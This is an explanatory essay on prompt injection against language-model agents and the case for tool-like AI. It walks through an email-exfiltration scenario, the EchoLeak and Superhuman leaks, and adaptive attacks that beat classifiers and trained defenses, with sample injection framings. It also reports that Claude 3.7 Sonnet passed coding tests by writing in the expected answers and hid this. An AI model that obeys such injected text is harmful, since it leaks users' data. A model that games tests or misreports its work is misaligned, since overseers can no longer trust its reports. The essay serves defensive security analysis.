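# Prompt injection defenses and the return to tool-like AI agents

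## How prompt injection takes over a language-model agent

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a language model. The attacker hides instructions in something the model will process, such as an email, a web page or a CV, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The attack was named in 2022, and nobody has yet found a way to rule it out. It was mostly a nuisance while language models only produced text, but it became a serious security problem when companies let them use inboxes, web browsers and file systems.

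Such software is an *agent*, a language model run in a loop in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. The strongest defenses against prompt injection restrict this freedom, for instance by fixing the agent's plan in advance or making it wait for a person's approval. That moves agents back towards the older idea of *tool AI*, which computes and displays answers but leaves every action to a person. How far back they have to go depends on what goes wrong inside an agent when an attack succeeds.

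### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. The rest of an agent is ordinary software built around the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), by OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin, explains how this works in Codex, the company's coding agent.

The software first assembles a *prompt*, which contains the developer's standing instructions, a list of functions the model may call, and the user's request. It converts the prompt into tokens, which are numbers standing for entries in the model's vocabulary, and the model generates more tokens in reply. The reply is either a final message to the user or a *tool call*, a request to run a function such as reading a file or sending an email. (This sense of "tool" is unrelated to tool AI.) If the reply is a tool call, the software runs the function, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again.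 The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times for a single request, until the model produces a final message.

Appending is the step that matters for security because on every pass the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, its own earlier output and the functions' results as a single sequence of tokens, and it picks the next step from the whole sequence. A conventional program has separate interfaces for different kinds of input. As Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, an agent holds them all in one context, with only textual separators between the trusted text of the developer and user and the *untrusted content* that anybody else could have written.

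### An assistant asked to summarize new mail

Suppose an email assistant can read its user's inbox and calendar and send mail. This example adapts one that the programmer Simon Willison described in *Prompt injection* (2023), when such assistants were still prototypes. The user asks for a summary of her three new messages. Two are ordinary. The third is from a stranger and includes a paragraph of instructions for the assistant to find private files in the mailbox and forward them to an outside address.

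1. The software builds the prompt from the developer's instructions, the list of functions and the user's request. Everyone whose words are in the prompt has a right to direct the assistant.
2. The model asks for a tool call that fetches the unread messages, which is just what the request needs.
3. The software fetches the three messages and appends their text. The stranger's paragraph now sits in the same token sequence as the user's request, a little further along.
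4. The software queries the model again. If the model treats the messages as material to summarize, it writes the summary and the loop ends. If it treats the stranger's paragraph as an instruction, it asks for a search for private files.
5. The software runs the search and appends what it finds. The model asks to send an email with the files attached, and the software sends it.
6. The model writes a summary of the new mail. The user has what she asked for and no reason to suspect anything.

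The user loses control of the agent at step 4, when the model chooses its next action. From then on, the stranger determines the agent's *control flow*, meaning which actions run, in what order and under what conditions. The rest of the system works as designed. The message could have sat in the inbox for months without doing harm. The send function sends mail from the user's account with the user's permission, so the mail server has no reason to reject it, and the stranger never logs in to anything.

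Superhuman, a commercial email product, had a very similar flaw. Willison reports in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* that when a user asked the assistant to summarize recent mail, one untrusted message could make it submit the contents of dozens of other emails, some of them financial, legal or medical, to a form the attacker controlled. The company has since fixed the flaw.

Developers try to keep the model from following injected orders at step 4. They label each stretch of the prompt with its role (developer's instructions, user, tool output and so on) and train models to use information from tool output but not follow orders in it. This often works. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) had agents summarize a web page containing a hidden order to upload a file of secrets. The order alone succeeded at most 2% of the time, except on one small model,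 where the rate was 26%. When they added a passage that imitated the model's own reasoning, success rose to between 56% and 70% on every model tested. In a parallel test with harmful chat requests, imitations with absurd justifications did about as well as those with plausible ones, but rewording the same argument so that it no longer sounded like the model's reasoning cut success from 61% to 10%.

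Ye and colleagues then examined the internal activations of four open-weight models to find the cause. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of the role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from a model's activations. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. Next they took real conversations and relabeled the users' messages as tool output. The classifier still identified these messages as user text, with an average probability between 76% and 88% depending on the model, suggesting that the labels did not determine how the models represented the messages internally. The probability that the classifier assigned to user text also predicted which attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts that put one fixed command in many different framings, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this probability was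 lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest.

The four models have only 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may distinguish roles better. Still, the result explains why a label is weak protection, since it is one of several cues and the attacker writes the others.

### Three kinds of harm

The email assistant can do its user three kinds of harm, and a defense against one may be useless against another.

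An *unauthorized action* is anything the assistant does that the user did not want, such as deleting messages or accepting a meeting. A *leak* is private data reaching someone who should not have it. Forwarding the files is both, but either can easily happen without the other. An assistant that empties the inbox has acted without authorization but leaked nothing. A leak may also happen without any action that the user would recognize as one. If the assistant's answer includes an image whose web address contains private data, displaying the answer can send that data out.

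In a *corrupted answer*, the stranger's message changes what the assistant says without making it take any action. The assistant might describe a fraudulent invoice as already approved, or leave a colleague's warning out of the summary. Willison's 2023 post gives a harmless example. The academic Mark Riedl added a line to his profile page, in white text on a white background, asking Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel, and Bing did. David C gives a more worrying example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A recruiter's system scores CVs against a job's requirements, and one candidate hides a line in their CV telling the system to approve the CV for interview.

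Researchers who work on agents tend to set this third harm aside. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) distinguishes content failures, in which a chatbot says something harmful, from authorization failures, in which an agent does something harmful, and concentrates on defenses against harmful actions. The CV does not fit neatly into either category, because the software only reports a score, but a person reads the score and invites the wrong candidate. A defense that supervises the assistant's actions cannot help here, since there is no action to supervise. Taking away the assistant's power to act would not help either, as long as it still reads the mail.

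### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison chose the name "prompt injection" because the attack resembles SQL injection, a database attack that dates from the 1990s and has a known fix.

Programs use a language called SQL to query databases. A carelessly written program pastes a visitor's input directly into a query template, such as one that looks up a record by username. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by a command, the quotation mark ends the username early and the database runs the command as code, even though the programmer meant the whole input to be data. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) compares prompt injection to this attack, using an example in which the command deletes the whole table of users.

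*Parameterized queries* prevent SQL injection. The program sends the query with a placeholder where the username belongs, and supplies the visitor's input separately, as a value. Because the query's structure is already fixed, if the visitor types a SQL command, the database just looks for a user with that name. The defense doesn't depend on recognizing malicious input. Narisetty and colleagues find the same pattern in other old vulnerabilities that came from mixing data with commands, including buffer overflows and cross-site scripting. Attempts to detect bad input fell short, and engineers then contained these vulnerabilities by changing the structure of the system.

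All this relies on SQL's grammar, which lets a parser distinguish commands from values. English has no such grammar. "Forward the contract to Alex" is the same string whether the user types it or a stranger's email contains it, and no rule of syntax marks it as an order in one case and a quotation in the other. In 2022, Willison hoped for something like parameterized queries for language models, with instructions in one slot and data in another. A variant of GPT-3 already had two such slots, but injections in the data slot still worked. By April 2023, he had added a note calling the idea extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

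Another difference is that a database query can treat a username as an inert value, but an assistant can't summarize an email without letting its content shape the output. Sometimes the user even wants the assistant to follow instructions in what it reads, as when she tells it to do whatever a colleague's latest message asks for. Wang and colleagues call such jobs context-dependent tasks and criticize existing tests for mostly leaving them out, which makes defenses that work by ignoring context look better than they are. For these tasks, knowing exactly who wrote each word would still not settle which words the assistant should act on.

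David C goes further, arguing that inside a language model there are no instructions or data, only next-token prediction, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix as SQL injection does. He instead compares it to the *confused deputy* problem, in which someone tricks a program into using privileges that they themselves lack. The email assistant is such a deputy because it is allowed to send the user's mail and the stranger is not. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable". He therefore says developers should limit the damage it can do, preferably with safeguards that do not themselves rely on a language model, and should not use a language model where the remaining risk is too great.

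A system that predicts tokens could in principle learn to keep track of who wrote what, so the argument from next-token prediction is weaker than it seems. Ye and colleagues treat training such a system as an open research problem, and David C says only that there is "a good chance" that no proper fix will come. But a developer who has to ship a product today needs to know only that current models offer no guaranteed boundary between text from different sources, and there is good evidence for that.

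### From the first examples to EchoLeak

On September 11, 2022, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, when asked to translate a sentence into French, would drop the task if the sentence told it to say something else. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" the next day. Within the week, a recruitment startup had released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work, and people were getting it to write threats against the president. This did little harm beyond embarrassment, but Willison was still worried. He wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits, but had no idea how to beat this one reliably.

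In these early cases the attacker was the person typing. Kai Greshake and colleagues named the variety that threatens agents *indirect prompt injection*, in which the attacker plants text where a model will encounter it while working. In one of their demonstrations, invisible text on a web page caused Microsoft's Bing Chat to coax out the user's name and pass it on through a deceptive link.

The best-documented leak from a deployed product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025 and reported it privately. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the attacker needed only to send an employee one email, worded like normal business correspondence. When the employee later asked Copilot about some internal matter, Copilot could pull the email into its prompt along with the company's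 own documents. Instructions hidden in the email then made Copilot write confidential details into its answer in a form that sent them to the attacker when the answer was displayed. The attack worked even though Copilot could not send email by itself. It also got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions and two further safeguards on what Copilot's answers could link to or load.

Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, and Aim Security published its findings on June 11. There was no evidence that anyone had used it against a real victim. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection extracted data from a production system, which somewhat overstates its novelty. On the day Aim published, Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, described it as an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products, each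 of which combined access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. EchoLeak did stand out because the victim only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question, without clicking on anything.

Attackers have since started using the technique. Around the end of April 2026, researchers at Google and the security company Forcepoint reported indirect prompt injection attacks on production systems in the wild, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* (Freestone, 2026). New flaws also keep appearing. In September 2026, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) described a set of weaknesses that could let prompt injection expose customer records held by Salesforce's agents.

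## The argument for tool AI and what would bear it out

The case for building AI as a tool is ten years older than prompt injection and had nothing to do with attackers. In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute. This small nonprofit expected somebody to eventually build an AI far more intelligent than humans, which would reshape the world to maximize a *utility function*, a mathematical statement of its goals. The institute therefore wanted to work out in advance a function that would be safe to maximize. Karnofsky thought this was very unlikely to succeed, and put the chance of catastrophe above 90% even if a hundred of the world's most qualified people had checked the design. He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind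 of AI, without a utility function driving it.

### Tool mode

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The software considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. Google Maps plans routes far better than Karnofsky does, but he still decides whether to drive, and the software has no goal that it could advance by tricking him.

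Karnofsky expressed the difference between a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions. Both start by calculating the action that would maximize some parameter P, given an existing set of data D. An agent then executes that action, while a tool displays the calculation in a form that a person can follow, including what the action would probably cause along the way and which other actions scored well. Programmers can choose display over execution wherever they can separate the calculation from the step after it, which Karnofsky believed was possible in nearly all modern software. IBM's Watson answered aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its top candidate answers with their scores.

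Karnofsky distinguished tool AI from the "Oracle AI" that the institute sometimes discussed, which has its own goals and answers questions from inside a sealed box. A tool wouldn't need a box because it would have no goals. It might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception. People could also inspect and experiment with its predictions before acting on them.

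He thought tools were more likely as well as safer. Practically every program he knew of could run as a tool. He also suspected, though without high confidence, that intelligence inherently involves considering and scoring possible actions before executing any. If so, programmers could always leave out the execution.

Some critics objected that a tool would have to collect data, which is already a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that the tool would work from a fixed data set. Beyond that, it might have a few simple, safe ways to get more data, such as querying one of Google's services, and would otherwise explain what it suggested collecting and why. Developers could later remove particular steps of human review, once it was clear that the process worked as intended. Karnofsky wanted AI to start in tool mode and gain autonomy gradually, as experience justified it.

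### Whether a person can check the answers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, responded the same year with *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He thought the English phrase "just make suggestions" hid several unsolved problems. Google Maps can't try every possible route, so it uses rules of thumb to narrow the search, and the route it displays depends partly on which rules its programmers chose. On harder problems, no program comes close to the best possible answer, and the user gets whichever good answer the search happens to find.

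The user then has to judge that answer. The true explanation for a chess computer's recommendation to move a pawn is a search tree with billions of positions. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody can confirm just by looking at the sequence that the protein will fold as predicted.

A developer might respond by having the tool favor plans that its user will understand. But then the program is choosing what to display by its effect on the reader. Yudkowsky borrowed an example of how this could go wrong from a commenter, Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool displays a report that he will certainly die of it soon. The tool does nothing else, but the patient kills himself. The disease is gone, the cure cost nothing, and the prediction was accurate.

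Stuart Armstrong made a related point in *Tools want to become agents* (2014). An intelligent AI is among its owner's most useful resources, so the best plan a tool could find for almost any goal is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan could do this without being explicit, by leading people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice, which would make the tool an agent in practice.

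In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, Karnofsky defended his proposal by describing a testing routine. The program computes a plan, prints it and answers questions about its effects. It follows fixed procedures instead of pursuing a goal, and it has no code for carrying out the plan. People study the output and adjust the program until the plans look safe. They then carry out the plans by other means, and automate more once they trust the results. Yudkowsky replied that Karnofsky had no way even to specify what he wanted. Karnofsky had built his example on AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent. AIXI can optimize only its own sensory input, and its users could not interpret its internal representations.

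Neither man could test any of this in 2012. Yudkowsky admitted that he had spent a lot of time trying to state precisely what people gain by approving an AI's suggestions, and had not made much progress. Testers can now measure part of that gain by planting prompt injections and counting how often the reviewer stops them.

### Whether anyone would settle for a tool

Yudkowsky also disputed that software naturally takes the form of a tool. People notice the programs that show them suggestions, but most code acts without human approval. A computer reallocates its memory, a car adjusts its fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. In these cases human advice is not worth the time and effort of getting it.

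Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* developed this into an economic argument. If a person accounts for half the time that a decision takes, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. By around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. A person in this position is no longer much of a safeguard, because their skills have faded and they introduce more errors than they correct. Gwern adds that customers never wanted advice for its own sake, and would rather be driven somewhere than be given directions.

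Gwern also argues that acting makes an AI more intelligent. A program that chooses which examples to study, or which experiment to run next, can learn far more from the same amount of data than one that takes whatever it is given. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games, and became superhuman only by playing against itself. He also offers a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as any tool. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, as a tool does, and it will do better wherever acting helps.

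The proof assumes that the agent can learn when not to act, and it leaves out adversaries. When a stranger can write part of what the agent reads, the stranger may be able to use every extra power the agent has, and the agent may do worse than a tool would. Gwern partly anticipated this when he conceded that fear of rare disasters, or of systematic failures "like hacking a drone fleet", might slow or stop the adoption of agents, although he expected the pressure to adopt them to persist.

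The argument from intelligence is also less relevant to security than it first appears. Most of Gwern's examples concern choices made during training or within a single computation, which don't put anyone's email at risk. A company could train a model by trial and error and then deploy it with no power to act. The exception is the ability to search, read the results and decide what to search for next, which a security restriction could limit.

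The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to Gwern that tools and agents specialize more than they compete. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), he compared intelligence to physical strength. Barak is much weaker than Olga Liashchuk, who can walk 24 meters carrying 300 kilograms, but with a forklift he is stronger than she is. He thought that language models were best understood as forklifts for intelligence, which are not agents but can make a person or another AI more intelligent. Developers had used the vast majority of their computing power to teach the models to predict text, and relatively little to adapt them afterwards. Barak accepted that people would build useful agents, but he expected most of the agents' intelligence to come from a component that does not itself act.

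Training has changed a good deal since then. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how developers scaled up prediction until about 2023, then shifted to large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a reward for what works. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so its gains over 18 months came entirely from later stages of training. This fits Gwern's argument better than Barak's. But Barak's division of labor may still be good engineering, since a developer can have one model do the reading and let another part of the system act.

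### What the evidence would have to show

The case for tool AI combines three claims: that developers will build tools, that people will be safe if a person makes the decisions, and that tools can do nearly as much as agents. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

Karnofsky's original forecast has failed. Companies now sell agents and are keen to sell more. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that users want agents and investors are excited about them. A narrower forecast, that attacks will push developers back towards tools, is still open. It would gain support if companies took powers away from their agents because of prompt injection, did so by default for ordinary customers, and did not later restore them. An optional safe mode that few people switch on would be weak evidence.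 The forecast would lose support if personal agents with broad access to people's accounts, such as OpenClaw and Meta's Muse, became popular anyway, or if companies responded to better defenses by giving agents more freedom. Even people who understand the danger are strongly tempted to give agents freedom. In a 2025 talk, Willison described the "enormous value" he gets from running coding agents with as few restrictions as possible, and how much the risks worry him.

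The safety claim depends on whether people refuse harmful proposals when they see them. It gains support if reviewers stop nearly all the attacks that testers plant, and loses support if they approve whatever appears on the screen. Users often skip this review altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without manual approval in over 40% of sessions, about twice the rate for new users.

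Even a perfect reviewer of actions would miss some attacks. Holding the data set D fixed does not make it trustworthy, because a stranger may have written part of it. The recruiter's CV-scoring system is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, yet a hidden line in a CV could still corrupt its score. EchoLeak is a more serious problem for the claim, because displaying Copilot's answer was enough to send data out. Tool mode prevents an AI from taking unauthorized actions by itself, but preventing leaks and corrupted answers requires additional defenses.

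It also matters why a defense works. If ordinary software stops an agent from sending files to an unknown address, the attack fails without a person deciding anything, so this is evidence for restricting agents, not for having a human decide. Willison considers such restrictions the only reliable way to prevent data theft. In his view, developers must deny the agent at least one part of what he calls the "lethal trifecta" (private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out). He rejects defenses that stop 99% of attacks because an attacker will look for the other 1%.

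The same reasoning casts doubt on Karnofsky's plan to remove human review as experience accumulates. A good record is evidence that a system handles the kinds of input it has already received. That evidence is useful when errors are accidental, but an attacker can look for a kind of input the system has never received.

The natural way to test the claim that tools can do nearly as much is to give the same model the same tasks with and without a restriction, and compare how many it completes. The smaller the loss, the stronger Karnofsky's case against Gwern's. However, the choice of tasks could easily decide the result. Fixing a plan in advance hardly hinders an agent that is paying a known bill, but it greatly hinders one that has to find out from its reading what to do next, as in the context-dependent tasks that most existing tests omit. The comparison should also count the user's time,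 because an agent that finishes every task but interrupts its user twenty times has done less than one that finishes them alone. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes in general terms that narrow permissions reduce exposure to attack but also reduce autonomy and add overhead.

### An AI's own goals and a stranger's instructions

The evidence from prompt injection concerns a different problem from the one debated in 2012. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were arguing about an AI much more intelligent than humans, whose own goals might be harmful. In a prompt injection attack, the harmful goal belongs to the attacker, and the model's fault is following instructions from the wrong person. Karnofsky trusted a tool mainly because it would have no motive to deceive. That doesn't help against injection, because a program without motives can still display an attacker's lie.

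Perhaps for this reason, writers on prompt injection have almost entirely ignored the tool AI debate, and no one seems to have connected the two explicitly. Rob Bowley, in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents anytime soon?*, comes closest. He suggests that a finance bot should draft payments for a person to approve, and that a support agent should suggest refunds but not issue them. This is very nearly Karnofsky's tool mode, but Bowley's concern is theft, and he never mentions the earlier debate. He also suggests running a software-maintenance agent in a sandbox, a highly isolated environment. This remedy differs from tool mode because the agent can still act on its own inside the sandbox.

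Defenses against prompt injection would also protect people from an AI with bad goals to varying degrees, depending on which parts of the system they trust. Limits on what an agent can access work well against both. An agent with no means of sending email cannot leak files by email, whether an injected instruction, its own goals or anything else led it to try. Such limits may be useful even when nobody is attacking. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) investigates whether agents choose more powerful tools than their tasks require, a question that earlier work on privileges had mostly neglected.

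Fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted content protects poorly against a model with bad goals, because the system will carry out whatever plan the model writes. Defenses that track which data came from untrusted sources have a similar gap, since they treat the model's own decisions as trusted. *Aren't AIs just tools?* gives a real case of misbehavior with no attacker and no injected text for a defense to find. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed coding tests by writing in the expected answers, and users reported that it hid what it had done.

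Human review could in principle catch both prompt injection and a superhuman AI with bad goals, but the AI would be better placed to deceive the reviewer. An injected message has to get past the model before it can mislead the reviewer, and its author may know little about either. A superhuman AI would write the explanation itself and could tailor it to the reviewer. Success against injection would therefore be only weak evidence that reviewers could supervise such an AI, but failure would be much stronger evidence that they couldn't, because people who miss an injected instruction are unlikely to catch a subtler deception.

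Prompt injection could therefore show that Karnofsky was right to recommend tools without confirming his reasons. Developers might have to build tools, yet learn little about whether tools much more intelligent than people would be safe.

### Four measures of autonomy

Whether agents have become more like tools depends on which of their properties is compared. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user, and stress that developers can choose this separately from the agent's capabilities. Each of their five levels gives the user a different role, as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They distinguish autonomy from *agency*, which depends on what the agent has the means to do. A program that can only use a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day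 without supervision.

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, argue that developers have to set an agent's autonomy and agency together, because an agent that people rarely correct should have less power to do damage. They describe a "supertool", which can change official records but waits for a person to trigger each step, and an "autonomous monitor", which runs by itself but can only read. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) proposes scoring agents' autonomy by inspecting their code for, among other things, which actions they can take and whether a person is involved.

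Prompt injection requires one more distinction, because the attack succeeds at the moment when a model reads a stranger's text and then chooses what to do. Four measures cover the respects that matter here:

| Measure | Most like a tool | Most like an unrestricted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Next step: who chooses it after the agent reads untrusted content | A person | The model that has just read the content |
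| Approval: who approves actions | A person approves each one | Nobody |
| Reach: what data and outbound channels the agent has | Only the data for the task, and no way to send it out | All the user's accounts and the open web |
| Unattended time: how long the agent runs without a person | It stops after each answer | Hours or days |

An *outbound channel* is any way for data to leave the agent's environment, such as an email, a web request or an image that loads from an outside server. Many designs fall between the extremes. For example, the system may follow a plan it fixed before reading anything untrusted, and a software rule or a second model may approve actions instead of a person.

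Some recent governance schemes draw much the same line on approval as Karnofsky did. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a system at level A1 can analyze and recommend but cannot itself cause any consequential effect, and a system at level A2 can act only after a person or an equivalent outside check approves. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) also marks the level at which "failures become actions rather than advice", although people still supervise the agent at that level.

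Reach has to be described carefully because a system's access to data can differ from its ability to send data out. Karnofsky's tool might have access to an enormous set of data but no way to send any of it out. An agent that can read only public web pages may have no secrets to leak, even if every outbound channel is open.

Unattended time is the easiest of the four to measure. Anthropic timed how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. For the longest one in a thousand, the time rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. But a faster model may do more in ten minutes than a slower one does in an hour, so two agents left unattended for the same time may not have the same amount of freedom.

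Restricting an agent on one of the four measures can justify relaxing the limits on another. Safin and Balta point out that limiting what an agent can do may make it acceptable to supervise it less. A company that cuts its agent off from private files might therefore decide it can safely leave the agent running overnight.

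## Filters and training against injected instructions

Restricting an agent makes it less useful. If developers could keep injected instructions away from the model, or train the model to ignore them, an agent could stay near the unrestricted end of all four measures of autonomy, and developers would have no reason to return to tools because of attacks. These defenses would also help against corrupted answers, since a model that ignores the hidden line in a CV gives the recruiter a score unaffected by it.

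### Classifiers, markers and ranked instructions

An *input classifier* is a separate model, usually a small one, that checks text for injections before the agent processes it. Developers train it on ordinary text and known attacks. If it flags an email, for example, the software withholds the email from the agent or returns a stock refusal. A classifier is easy to add to an existing product because the agent doesn't change. But someone has to decide how strict to make it, because a stricter setting stops more attacks but also blocks more ordinary mail.

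Other defenses leave the untrusted text in place and try to make clearer how the model should treat it. *Spotlighting* separates trusted from untrusted text with delimiters and tells the model which to follow. Microsoft combines it with a detection product called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. *Prompt sandwiching* repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model does not lose track of it.

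In *instruction-hierarchy training*, the developer ranks the sources of text, typically with the developer's instructions at the top and tool output at the bottom, and trains the model on examples where the sources conflict, rewarding it for obeying the higher-ranked one. Narisetty and colleagues cite two tests of this approach on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in which existing attacks still scored 0.68 and 0.75 out of 1. A related method, StruQ (for "structured queries"), gives the model the separate slots for instructions and data that Willison hoped for in 2022, and trains it to ignore commands in the data slot.

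All these defenses rely on a model to judge text correctly, so none offers the guarantee that a parameterized query does. Many of their designers still reported that almost no attacks got through.

### Twelve defenses against adaptive attacks

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defenses against stronger, *adaptive attacks*, in which the attacker takes the defense into account and keeps adjusting. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each attack was a loop that proposed candidate injections, scored them against the defended system, and used the best ones to produce the next batch.

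They ran this loop in four ways. Gradient attacks use the model's internals to calculate which wording changes would help, but they are still unreliable for text. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes injections and learns from its scores. Search attacks keep a population of injections and use a language model to vary the most successful ones. In an online competition, more than 500 people wrote injections by hand.

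Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a test suite of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. The search attack succeeded over 95% of the time against both. One of its injections presented inviting an outsider to the workspace as the first step of a one-time validation required to write to a Slack channel. Prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request, doesn't stop this because the malicious steps look like a way to complete that request.

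Training did no better. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, while the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Against StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attack used text in the data slot to make the model output a chosen phrase in every case. Most of the successful attacks on trained models imitated the developer's instructions, much like the role confusion that Ye and colleagues later traced inside models.

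Three of the four classifiers missed more than 90% of search attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, missed 71%. One injection that got past a classifier was a note saying that company policy required anyone rescheduling a meeting to log the change by deleting a certain temporary file. An office may well have such a rule, so a classifier that sees only the note has little reason to flag it, and one strict enough to do so would also flag a lot of legitimate mail. Combining several classifiers did not solve the problem.

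The last group of defenses relied on a secret. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarize. If the agent makes the same tool calls both times, the content must have prompted them. The search attack beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how the defense worked. With that information, it reached 95% by adding a line telling any system summarizing the file to ignore the injected instructions.

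People were the best attackers. Nasr and colleagues compared human contestants with the search attack on a selection of scenarios. The search attack succeeded in 69% of them, while the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

Two of the twelve defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target *jailbreaks*, in which the attacker is the user, but they were broken in the same way. A more serious limitation is that Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in the classifier tests, also told them how confident the classifier was. A stranger emailing somebody's assistant gets no such feedback. The experiments therefore show that a determined attacker can get past these defenses, but not how often real attackers would.

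### Why the original tests looked so good

Most designers had tested their defenses on a fixed list of attacks that had worked against earlier models, and some had used similar attacks to build the defense. A good result therefore showed mainly that the defense stopped attacks like those its designers already knew. Narisetty and colleagues describe a detector, Attention Tracker, that separated injections from ordinary text perfectly on standard tests but missed 69% of injections on another set. It missed all of them once attackers added some separator tokens.

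Researchers had made the same mistake with image classifiers a decade earlier, when variants of simple, known attacks repeatedly broke defenses published at top conferences. They eventually had a standard way to test image defenses, because algorithms that needed little compute could find damaging inputs far better than any person. Text has no equivalent algorithm. GCG, a well-known one, takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to optimize a string of just 20 tokens, so reusing an old list of attacks is much less work. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 attack papers they surveyed generated attacks by automated optimization, while researchers were still testing defenses mostly against handwritten templates.

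An adaptive test can break a defense, but even a good test can't prove that nobody else will break it. This also applies to defenses that check an agent's actions with ordinary software, such as Progent, which withstood a small adaptive test by Narisetty and colleagues.

Nasr and colleagues still saw some use for filters, since classifiers take little compute to run and stop careless attackers. They also pointed out that one kind of training made image recognition models robust, at least to the kinds of attack it covered. In this training, developers generated fresh attacks against the model throughout the process, instead of collecting them beforehand.

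### What a hundred attempts add

An attacker can easily send more emails, so the success rate of a single attempt can be misleading. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack on the Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63.0% within a hundred. Rival models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, had rates as high as 92%.

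If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.953ⁿ, which is 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. Gray Swan measured a rate close to the first figure but far below the second.

| Attempts | Measured | If all attempts were independent | If 37% of cases never broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
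| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The gap means that cases that survived the early attempts tended to survive later ones too. Of the cases still unbroken after ten attempts, 44% broke during the next ninety, or roughly 0.65% per attempt, which is about a seventh of the initial rate.

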